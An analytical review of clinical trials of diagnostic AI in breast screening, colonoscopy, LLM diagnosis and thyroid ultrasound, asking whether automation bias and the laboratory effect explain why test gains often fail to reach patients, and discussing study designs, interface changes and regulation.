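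Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. They matter because a screening method could find more slow-growing cancers while missing the dangerous ones. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 12% fewer. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse on this measure but did not show that it was better. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes, 43 against 59, though chance could explain that difference too.

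Most of the statistically significant rise in sensitivity (P = .031) came from finding more cancers at screening, not from a fall in interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. If interval cancers had not fallen at all, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%, which is roughly two-thirds of the improvement. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Radiologists might have found them at the next screening anyway, or some might never have harmed the woman, which is called overdiagnosis. Lund University describes the extra cancers as mostly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is more encouraging than the extra DCIS that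 radiologists found with the older mammography software. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### Why neither effect cancelled the benefit

The laboratory effect is unlikely to have distorted this result much, because the radiologists in both groups were reading real patients' mammograms at the usual prevalence of cancer. They knew they were in a trial and which examinations came with AI, so they may have been more careful than usual. But that would apply to both groups unless the AI itself made them more careful.

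Automation bias could have done harm, particularly among women with low scores, who no longer had a second reader, but the AI's accuracy limited the damage. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Transpara correctly classifies most of the cancers that radiologists find at screening and about half of interval cancers. If "most" means 90%, the software would give a reassuring score to 0.5 of the 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women that two radiologists find without AI. Even if radiologists missed all of those because of the score, they could make up the loss by finding interval cancers that the software would flag (0.9 per 1,000) and cancers that would otherwise have waited for the next screening.

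Using the scores to assign readers probably helped as well. Suppose 8 in 1,000 women have a cancer that will be found at screening or within two years, and 80% of them are in the tenth of women with the highest scores. About one in 16 women in that group would have cancer, compared with one in 560 of the others. A radiologist therefore has good reason to search a high-score examination thoroughly, and a second radiologist reads it too. With the older software, only around one mark in 450 would have been correct. High scores in MASAI were rare enough and right often enough to be worth the radiologists' attention. They may even have counteracted the prevalence effect by identifying a group of women in whom cancer was not rare.

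The radiologists also used their own judgment instead of simply following the scores. In an interim analysis of 80,033 women, they recalled 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the other group, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. If about 10% of women had high scores and radiologists recalled 2.2% overall, they must have cleared at least three-quarters of the high-score group. Specialists in a screening programme constantly practise dismissing harmless findings, and Swedish radiologists recall far fewer women than the American radiologists in the older CAD studies did.

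MASAI can't separate these explanations, because it compared one whole way of working with another. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, gives some evidence that the software itself is good enough to help. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's results, so automation bias couldn't have affected their first readings. A high AI score could then send a woman's images to a group discussion even if both radiologists had cleared her. Adding the AI in this way also outperformed standard double reading.

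Automation bias may still have occurred in MASAI. Some of the 82 women with interval cancers may have received a low AI score that led the radiologist to search less carefully. The trial, which tested one AI product in one country, shows that any such losses were smaller than the gains from using AI.

### Colonoscopy: large gains in some trials and none in others

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and removes growths called polyps. The main measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer. The AI analyzes the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

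The early randomised trials were very favourable. In two that Sánchez describes, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% among 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% among 1,058. Later studies in ordinary practice had mixed results. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports a randomised trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, and *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reports one at five outpatient centres. A Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, assigned patients by a method that was not fully random. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* compared three doctors' results at a rural American centre before and after the centre began using AI.

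| Study | Examinations | Detection rate without AI | Detection rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven hospitals, Europe and Canada | 497 | 37.7% | 38.4% |
| Five outpatient centres | 914 | 32.9% | 34.5% |
| Four Danish centres | 795 | 46.6% | 59.1% |
| Rural American centre | 2,872 | 30.1% | 35.8% |

Chance explains some of this disagreement. The difference in the seven-hospital trial has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients and found that three widely tested products raised the detection rate by 15% to 26% in relative terms. The seven-hospital result does not rule out a 15% increase, which would have raised the detection rate there from 37.7% to about 43%.

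The choice of measure also matters. In the 685-patient trial, the gain came mostly from adenomas smaller than 10 mm. In the seven-hospital trial, endoscopists did not find adenomas in more patients with AI, but they did find more sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer (0.30 per examination versus 0.19, P = .049). *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* also reports no significant gain in adenomas but more serrated lesions. The AI may therefore have helped in ways that adenoma detection figures don't measure.

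AI might also add less where endoscopists already find many adenomas. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, tested it on 1,356 people in such hospitals in Taiwan. Detection rose significantly only in an exploratory subgroup of people who had tested positive for blood in the stool. The extra adenomas were tiny, and finding them led to more frequent follow-up examinations. But the Danish endoscopists also started with a high detection rate, and it rose by more than 12 points. Only those who had done over 1,000 colonoscopies improved significantly, the opposite of what we would expect if AI mainly made up for a lack of skill.

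### Do the two effects explain the mixed results?

All of these studies involved real patients, so the laboratory effect in its plain form can't explain why some trials found a gain and others did not, but a weaker version might. Endoscopists can see whether the AI is on, and those who know that investigators are comparing the two conditions may inspect the bowel more carefully when it is. In the 685-patient trial, the time spent inspecting the bowel did not change, which counts against this explanation there. But in a Norwegian study, endoscopists took longer when they used AI.

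Endoscopists with automation bias would watch for the AI's boxes instead of searching the whole picture. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), the Norwegian study, cites an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on. This could mean that they searched less of the picture or that they searched it more efficiently. To show automation bias, investigators would have to count the polyps that the AI did not mark and that endoscopists missed but would have found without it. None of the trials in the table reports this count.

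Endoscopists may also have made the opposite mistake. Some in Norway found the alert sound disturbing and the false boxes tiring, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may be reluctant to use a tool meant to improve their performance. With AI, the seven less experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of examinations, up from 31.9%. For the six experienced ones, the rate was 26.7% with AI and 28.3% before it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The Danish trial used the same AI product and also divided the groups at 1,000 colonoscopies, but different groups benefited in the two studies. The Norwegian study didn't count polyps under 5 mm and excluded patients referred by the national screening programme after a positive stool test, so experienced endoscopists there may have had fewer chances to show an improvement.

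### Whether endoscopists lose skill

Routine use of AI might also make endoscopists worse when they work without it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published the first direct evidence, from four Polish centres. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of their unaided colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

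The adenoma detection rate in unaided examinations was lower after the centres introduced AI. This would not be automation bias, because the AI was off during those examinations. It might be a lasting effect of relying on advice, or it might not be a loss of skill at all. The study design did not ensure that the endoscopists examined similar patients in the two periods. Once they had AI, they may have used it more often for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer adenomas to find in the unaided examinations. The detection rate was still lower after the investigators adjusted for several differences between patients, but they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded.

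In the Norwegian study, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Their detection rate for polyps of at least 5 mm was not significantly different after they stopped using AI than before they started.

| | Before AI | After AI | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
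| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The apparent improvement in the second row comes almost entirely from a change in who did the colonoscopies. Three of the seven endoscopists performed very few in the last phase, and all three had below-average detection rates. If each endoscopist had kept the same rate as before AI, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%. The odds ratio, which allows for differences between endoscopists, is therefore close to 1.

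The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Polish odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, which overlaps with the interval for experienced Norwegian endoscopists. A modest loss of skill would fit both results. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when their unaided work was measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss might last only as long as endoscopists keep switching between working with and without AI.

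Learning with AI may help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six endoscopists after their training in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, and found better results among those who had trained with AI. The group was so small that the difference could come from the individuals rather than the training.

If clinicians lose skill through working with AI, comparing their detection rates with and without AI would also overstate its benefit. If unaided detection falls from 28% to 22% after AI is introduced, and detection with AI is 28%, a comparison at that point would show a gain of 6 percentage points, even though patients would be no better off than before.

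### Language models: better diagnoses, similar outcomes

In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI describes a study published in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

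These results measure what the system can do alone and are a poor guide to how much it would help a doctor. The gap between the AI and the physicians was 47 points on the very hard cases but 33 on the typical ones, so the choice of cases alone changes the AI's apparent advantage. The physicians were also working under study conditions, whereas in practice a generalist can refer a patient with a baffling case to a specialist.

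Whether doctors benefit from a better model seems to depend partly on how they work with it. In the earlier trial of GPT-4, doctors with access to the model scored hardly better than those without it. Cohen's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a later, more structured Stanford experiment, in which seventy physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with theirs and set out where they disagreed.

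| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who gave their view before the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's view first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's output, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted it, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The experiment also revealed a problem distinct from the laboratory effect and automation bias. When the physician answered first, the AI tended to repeat the physician's diagnoses, and if it repeated a mistake, it couldn't correct it, however carefully the physician considered its advice. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

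Unlike these studies, a trial in Kenya followed patients. It tested AI Consult, a language-model tool that advises clinicians as they work. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* (2026) reports that the tool improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure.

Automation bias can't easily explain that result. If clinicians had followed enough wrong advice to cancel the benefit, their diagnoses would not have improved. The laboratory effect doesn't explain it either, since diagnoses improved in working clinics. The explanation lies between the diagnosis and the patient's recovery. Some patients get better whatever the diagnosis, some can't afford the right drug or stop taking it, and for some the right treatment fails.

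A real benefit can also become too small to detect at this stage. Suppose treatment fails in 10% of patients, misdiagnosis causes a quarter of those failures, and the AI prevents a fifth of those misdiagnoses. The failure rate would drop from 10% to 9.5%. A trial would need about 55,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The finding of "no significant reduction" in Kenya therefore doesn't rule out a benefit that would matter across a whole country.

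### Thyroid ultrasound: the AI depends on the picture

Lumps in the thyroid gland are common and mostly harmless, and doctors use ultrasound to decide which ones need a biopsy. S-Detect, a program built into Samsung's ultrasound machines, labels a lump "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant". It did well in tests. *Diagnostic accuracy of S-Detect in distinguishing benign and malignant thyroid nodules* pooled results for 2,713 lumps and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 74%. In *Comparison of an AI-assisted system (S-detect) and sonographers of different experience levels*, S-Detect had an AUC of 0.884, compared with 0.749 for junior physicians.

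In most earlier studies, however, very experienced operators took the images and picked the best one for the AI. Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, tested what happens when the people meant to benefit from the AI do the scanning. Eight medical students, three junior doctors and nine more experienced ones each scanned the same five patients, chose an image for S-Detect to analyse, and classified the lump before and after seeing the result.

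The AI was right in 71% of scans on average, but its accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% across operators. It classified two of the four harmless lumps correctly in every scan, the third in 90% of scans and the fourth in 55%. It did worst on the fifth lump, the only cancer, which it classified as malignant in just 15% of scans.

The range from 40% to 100% doesn't show that some operators are consistently better at supplying images to the AI. With five patients, 40% means two right answers, and the AI was always right about two of the lumps, so no operator with a complete set of results could have scored lower. If all 20 operators had been equally good at obtaining images, and the AI's success on each lump had varied at random from scan to scan, we would still expect about one of them to score 40% and one or two to score 100%. The AI also did no better with images from the experienced group,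 even though experts had rated that group's scanning skills much higher.

The experiment shows that the AI can give different answers about the same lump on the same machine, depending on the image it receives. Edström and colleagues think the main reason is that S-Detect analyses a single flat slice, and operators chose different slices. No test on stored images could have revealed this, because everyone in such a test uses the same picture.

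The AI did not improve the operators' decisions. They were right about whether to recommend a biopsy in about 70% of cases before seeing the AI's result and 69% after. They changed their recommendation in 11 cases, from wrong to right in four and from right to wrong in seven. A split of seven to four could easily be chance, so the seven are not good evidence of automation bias.

Some of those seven may have followed correct advice. S-Detect estimates whether a lump is cancer, but the decision to take a biopsy depends on how suspicious the lump looks and how large it is. The experts who set the standard recommended a biopsy for four of the five patients, although only one had cancer. One of the four had a large harmless lump, which S-Detect correctly called benign in 90% of scans, and four of the 11 changes concerned that patient. An operator who saw "possibly benign" and dropped the biopsy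 would have made what the experts considered the wrong decision, even though the AI was correct that the lump was benign.

Edström's experiment was still partly a laboratory study, because the patients were volunteers whose diagnoses were already known and the operators had ten minutes with each. It was closer to clinical practice than a test on stored images, but five patients are far too few to estimate how accurate S-Detect would be in a clinic.

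### Separating the rival causes

The clearest way to distinguish other causes from the laboratory effect and automation bias is to look for shortfalls that would occur even if clinicians behaved perfectly. In the first two phases of the Norwegian colonoscopy study, endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. A clinic with a higher proportion of inflammatory bowel disease patients will therefore have a lower detection rate, even if its AI and endoscopists perform equally well.

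Selection can mislead in thyroid studies too. Researchers often test AI on lumps that surgeons have removed, because the diagnosis is certain only after removal. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, warn that this leaves out most harmless lumps, which surgeons don't operate on, so the results may not apply to patients at their first ultrasound. They also note that an AI trained to recognise every cancer may lead doctors to treat some that would never have caused trouble, in which case the AI works as trained but patients are no better off.

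Poor images can reduce an AI's accuracy even when the patients are the same. Li and Wang describe an AI whose AUC on the same 100 slides of thyroid cells was 0.978 with images from a laboratory scanner and 0.895 with images from a smartphone. After the developers trained it on a wider range of colours, its AUC on the smartphone images rose to 0.960. No clinician took part, so neither automation bias nor the laboratory effect could have contributed to the drop.

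Sometimes the software is not good enough. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. About 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw the alerts one patient at a time had little chance of noticing how badly it performed overall.

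A diagnostic tool's effect on workflow can matter more than its diagnoses. In a trial at four American stroke centres, software that detected blocked arteries on brain scans and alerted the team through a messaging app brought clot removal forward by about 11 minutes. The benefit depended on the alert reaching the right people when they were free to respond. The trial had only 243 treated patients, too few to show whether the time saved left them less disabled.

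### How many of the shortfalls the two effects explain

| Shortfall | Best-supported explanation | Possible role of the two effects |
|---|---|---|
| No clear gain in some colonoscopy trials | Small trials, different patients, choice of measure | Automation bias is plausible but unmeasured |
| Lower unaided detection in Poland | Lost skill or a change of patients | Not automation bias, since the AI was off |
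| Little gain from GPT-4 on written cases | Doctors did not obtain or accept its good advice | The reverse of automation bias; all results came from a study |
| No significant fall in treatment failure in Kenya | Limits of treatment, or a benefit too small to detect | Neither is needed, since diagnoses improved |
| No better biopsy decisions with S-Detect | Variable images, and output that did not match the decision | At most a few of the seven harmful changes |
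| Missed sepsis in American hospitals | Inaccurate software | Neither is needed |

Neither the laboratory effect nor automation bias is the best-supported explanation for any of the six. This finding is limited because most of these studies could not have detected automation bias. Of the studies with live patients, only the S-Detect experiment recorded each clinician's decision both before and after the AI's advice. The colonoscopy trials measured only the net result, so extra polyps found with the AI can hide others that endoscopists missed because of it.

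The evidence is against the strong claim that the two effects are the usual reason good test results don't carry over to patients. MASAI produced a larger gain than reader studies had suggested, and the thyroid and sepsis software fell short before any clinician could misuse its advice. A wider analysis of 52 studies also found that clinicians with AI performed on average seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, according to Hindustan Times. But fewer than half of the human-AI teams did better than both the clinician and the AI working separately. In the rest, either the AI added nothing to the clinician's performance, or the clinician failed to get the full benefit of a more accurate AI. Either accepting the AI's mistakes or rejecting its good advice would produce the second result.

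## Ways to detect and limit the two effects

Investigators can look directly for the misses that an AI causes, but the easier methods work only under study conditions, and the others need many patients or careful preparation.

### What each study design can detect

| Design | Automation bias | Laboratory effect | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader study with answers before and after advice | Yes, under study conditions | No | First answers may be less careful than usual |
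| Known cases inserted into routine work | Yes, if only some readers see the AI's output | Yes, if readers also see the cases in a study | Disguising the cases |
| Silent running | No, but it supplies an unaided baseline | No | Waiting for the true diagnoses |
| Randomised trial in a clinic | Only if investigators know the AI's errors in both groups | Only by comparison with a reader study | Very large numbers of patients |
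| Audit after release | It can raise a suspicion | No | No unaided group |

The easiest study to run is a reader study that records each answer before and after the AI's advice. Investigators can also ask readers why they changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave a fairly even mix of reasons for changing a mammogram's category, such as that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked or that they trusted it more than their own first judgment. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

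These answers help distinguish real reconsideration from deference to the AI, but people don't always know why they changed their minds. Asking clinicians how much they trust an AI is even less informative. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot study in which participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

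### Known cases in routine work

A hospital could study readers at work by adding known cancers to their routine cases, as Evans and colleagues did. To test for automation bias, it would choose cancers that the AI misses and decide at random whether the reader sees the AI's output. If readers find 70% of these cancers unaided and 50% with the AI, about 90 readings in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Waiting for the AI's rare misses to occur in routine cases would take far longer.

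Investigators could detect the laboratory effect by having the readers later reinterpret the same cases in a study, with and without the AI, and comparing the AI's benefit there with its benefit in the clinic.

The inserted cases need convincing records and earlier images, and someone has to intercept the reports before they lead to biopsy appointments. The cases also have to be rare. If they make up no more than 0.5% of the work, 180 of them require about 36,000 routine examinations, so only a large screening programme or a group of hospitals could do this quickly. The readers must agree to take part, which may make them more careful, although they won't know which cases are being checked.

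### From silent running to a randomised trial

If a hospital first runs the AI silently, with its output hidden from clinicians, it can record which cancers the AI misses and what share of those misses the clinicians find. It can then check whether that share falls once clinicians see the output. A fall from 70% to 50%, for example, would suggest automation bias, though new staff, different patients or a software update could also cause the drop.

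A randomised trial avoids that problem if the AI analyses every case but clinicians see its output in only half of them. Cusacovich and colleagues used this design for their simulated consultations. Because the investigators know which cases the AI got wrong in both groups, they can compare how clinicians did on those cases with and without its output.

Even very large trials would include few cancers that the AI misses. The MASAI trial had about 53,000 women in each group. If the AI missed one cancer per 1,000 women, each group would include about 53 such cancers. If readers' sensitivity on those cancers started at 70%, the trial could reliably detect only a fall of about 26 percentage points or more.

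Investigators also have to wait to learn what readers missed. Data collection for one CAD trial took more than seven years, according to Kunar.

A trial in a working clinic avoids most of the laboratory effect but doesn't measure it. To measure the effect, investigators would have to compare the AI's benefit in the trial with its benefit in a reader study that used the same software and similar readers and cases. If the benefit was 5 points in the reader study and 1 point in the clinic, they could use the silent-running results to check whether the software itself had become less accurate.

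Smaller studies can still show how clinicians respond to AI advice. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting early studies of AI in live care, asks investigators to report how often clinicians agreed with the system and when its advice changed their minds. A small study is unlikely to include many AI errors, but researchers could combine results from several studies that followed the guideline.

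### Audits after release

*The medical algorithmic audit* proposes that hospitals and developers share responsibility for investigating an AI's errors. It adapts an existing process with five steps: defining what the AI is for, mapping how people will use it, collecting the relevant documents, testing it, and deciding what to change. Auditors list the ways the system could fail and rank them by risk. The developer can change the software, and the hospital can change how its staff use it.

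Staff may blame every error on the software, so auditors need to be able to recognise errors caused by poor images or by users. Automation bias is difficult to recognise in an audit. Karraz and Shahin (2026) point out in *MDEF-AI* that if the AI does not flag a tumour and the radiologist misses it, the incident report will usually record only the radiologist's mistake.

A hospital can store the AI's output for every case, including those it did not flag. When a patient later turns out to have had a missed cancer, an auditor can then look up what the radiologist saw on the screen. To estimate how many of these cancers the radiologist would have missed without the AI, the hospital also needs results from unaided reading, either from a silent phase or from a set of inserted cases.

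### Showing the marks later

Once investigators know that readers rely too much on an AI, they can try changing how it presents its advice, for example by hiding its marks until the reader has searched the image.

Experiments with volunteers provide good evidence that visible marks affect the search. In *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) asked 47 people with no medical training to search for targets with and without CAD. In the first of two experiments, volunteers using CAD found 97% of the marked targets but only 56% of the unmarked ones, while those searching without CAD found 81% of all targets, according to Health Imaging's *Missing the mark*. If the marked and unmarked targets were equally hard to see, CAD increased the total number found only if it marked more than about 61% of them. The effect was weaker in the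 second experiment, where the targets looked more like the other objects.

Kunar compared different ways of showing the marks. In each of two experiments, 20 students with no previous training in mammography looked at 1,000 mammograms under each of two conditions. A tenth of the images contained a cancer. CAD marked the cancer in 60% of these, marked the wrong place in another 20%, and marked nothing in the other 20%. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images.

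| | Marks shown at once | Marks shown after the student's own search |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers missed | 29% | 21% |
| Correctly marked cancers missed | 6% | 11% |

Delaying the marks reduced misses without a significant change in false alarms. The clearest improvement was on cancers where CAD had marked the wrong place. On cancers with no mark, the difference was not significant, so the experiment gives little evidence that the delay prevents omission errors. But the students missed more of the correctly marked cancers when the marks came later, perhaps because they had already made up their minds.

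The better order therefore depends on how accurate the software is. If the students had behaved the same way with an AI that marked more than about 75% to 85% of cancers correctly, they would have missed fewer cancers by seeing the marks from the start. The exact figure depends on whether the overall miss rates in the table give more weight to more common kinds of cancer. Some current systems are in or above that range, so a rule based on older CAD might be wrong for them. But people may also rely more on a more accurate system, which would make early marks more harmful when it fails.

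In the other experiment, students could choose to see the marks after their own search, and did so on only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than when the marks appeared automatically (32% compared with 26%), but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). They did not choose to see the marks significantly more often when a cancer was present. Making an AI optional therefore reduces over-reliance partly because people use it less, and they may not know when they need it.

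The students worked quickly, averaging 1.3 seconds for their first answer and 0.5 seconds for their second in the experiment with delayed marks. In the experiment with optional marks, Kunar excluded 14% of the responses as outliers. Radiologists search mammograms much more thoroughly, so the delay might benefit them either more or less than it did the students.

### Whether readers search less when they expect help

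Delaying the computer's marks works only if the reader first searches the image thoroughly. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) asked 52 non-experts to look for clusters of tiny bright spots in 100 artificial images. Eye tracking of 48 of them showed that they covered less of the image on their first search when they knew that CAD marks would follow than when they had no CAD.

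This less thorough search did no measurable harm. The participants found about as many unmarked targets as they did without CAD, and many more of the marked ones. But it affects any study that treats readers' answers before they see the advice as their unaided performance. Suppose readers would find 80% of cancers without CAD. If they find only 76% on their first search because they expect help, and 84% after seeing the marks, the study would report a gain of 8 points when the true gain was 4. Du-Crow and colleagues conclude that studies of CAD should allow for this.

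Kunar believes the results with delayed marks count against this objection, but they don't rule it out, because both sets of results came from people using CAD. Delayed marks could be better than immediate ones and still make the first search less thorough than it would be without CAD.

An eye-tracking study is somewhat reassuring. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and were more accurate overall with AI, according to RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*. Their average sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not differ significantly with and without AI. *Sharper Screening* reports that they tended to look at more of the breast before turning on the AI's marks and then concentrated on the marked areas. But this compares two stages of one reading. Answering Du-Crow's objection would require comparing the first stage with the same radiologists'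 searches when they knew no marks would follow.

Asking clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance on that advice, but Karraz and Shahin argue that it offers no protection when the AI finds nothing. In their example, a radiologist has to record an independent assessment only when the AI flags an image. If the AI misses a nodule, the requirement doesn't apply, and the radiologist may take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

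They have not tested this idea. A hospital can fix the weakness in their example by requiring readers to give a first answer for every image before anyone knows whether the AI has flagged it. This takes more time, and readers could still search less carefully because they expect the AI to catch what they miss.

Hospitals can also keep the AI's output from the first readers altogether, as in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, and have radiologists discuss the case if the AI disagrees with those readers. The discussion could still introduce automation bias, and each disagreement adds to the radiologists' work.

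Restricting AI to some clinicians is less promising. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* argues that junior doctors stand to gain the most from correct alerts and lose the most from wrong ones, so a hospital that kept the AI from them would deny them its benefit and protection. Senior doctors can benefit too. Emergency medicine specialists in that study improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases.

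### Warning clinicians about doubtful advice

Developers can show how likely advice is to be right instead of changing when it appears. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The investigators had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

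One group of physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the second group's reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

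If the warnings made no difference on the three cases with correct advice, they raised scores on the other three by about 15 points. In the same group's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, errors in half of the recommendations lowered physicians' scores by 14 points across six cases. The warnings may have recovered about half of that loss, but this is a rough comparison because the trials used different physicians and a different version of ChatGPT.

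Qazi and colleagues describe the warnings as a nudge, meaning a change in presentation that leaves people free to choose. But the warnings also gave physicians new evidence about the case, because they were in effect a second opinion from three other models. The physicians may have thought more carefully, or they may have just followed the traffic light instead of ChatGPT. To find out which, the investigators would need some cases where the light was wrong.

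The inserted errors may also have made the warnings look more useful than they would be in the clinic. Other models can probably detect an error that an investigator has added to an otherwise sound answer. If ChatGPT made a mistake of its own because the case was misleading, the other models might make the same mistake and show a green light, which could increase automation bias. If the other models can reliably detect wrong advice, a developer could instead use them to correct it before any physician sees it.

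Nudges have had mixed results in routine care. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes prompts in electronic health records that improved adherence to a diabetes guideline by about 5 percentage points in two pilot clinics, but had no effect in the randomised trial that followed. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* pooled studies of nudges that encouraged clinicians to discuss patients' wishes about their care, and found that the odds of a documented discussion were 3.3 times higher with the nudges. Many of those studies had a risk of bias, and it is easier to get clinicians to record a conversation than to notice a wrong diagnosis.

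### Rules on over-reliance

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Its rule on human oversight, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. Those people must also be able "to remain aware" that they may tend to rely on the system too much. Most diagnostic AI counts as high-risk because it is a regulated medical device.

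The rule does not yet apply to these devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for high-risk AI in regulated products. The date was a year earlier until an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Council of the EU says the Act was amended partly because the technical standards that developers need in order to comply were late.

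Article 14 may never apply to medical devices in its current form. In December 2025, the Commission proposed exempting AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, though it could adopt specific rules for them later, as the Petrie-Flom Center explains. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee backed removing duplicate requirements and asked the Commission for rules tailored to these devices. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*.

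Even if the article is kept, awareness may not help much. A 20-hour course did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from wrong recommendations. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that because the Act focuses on developers, it does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. A radiologist with 100 scans to read before lunch may know about automation bias but have no time to guard against it.

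US rules also depend on the clinician's review. By law, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, provided that, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on this law in January 2026. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so it affects tools that work from records and written notes more than the radiology products discussed earlier.

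The condition assumes that clinicians who can check the basis for advice will not rely mainly on the advice. This assumption may not hold. In the 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians were less accurate when they used a biased model, and image explanations recovered little of the lost accuracy. A written explanation might be easier to check than a highlighted image, but a clinician still has to take the time to read it and know enough to find the flaw.

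### Who gets the blame for disagreeing with an AI

A right to override an AI is less useful if clinicians expect to be punished for overriding it. In one experiment, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had disagreed with an AI and turned out to be wrong. 75% of jurors found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result.

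If the two groups were the same size, the difference of 22 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The jurors may have seen the second reading as evidence of care. Recording a first answer for every scan would give a hospital data for detecting automation bias and might also protect its radiologists in court.

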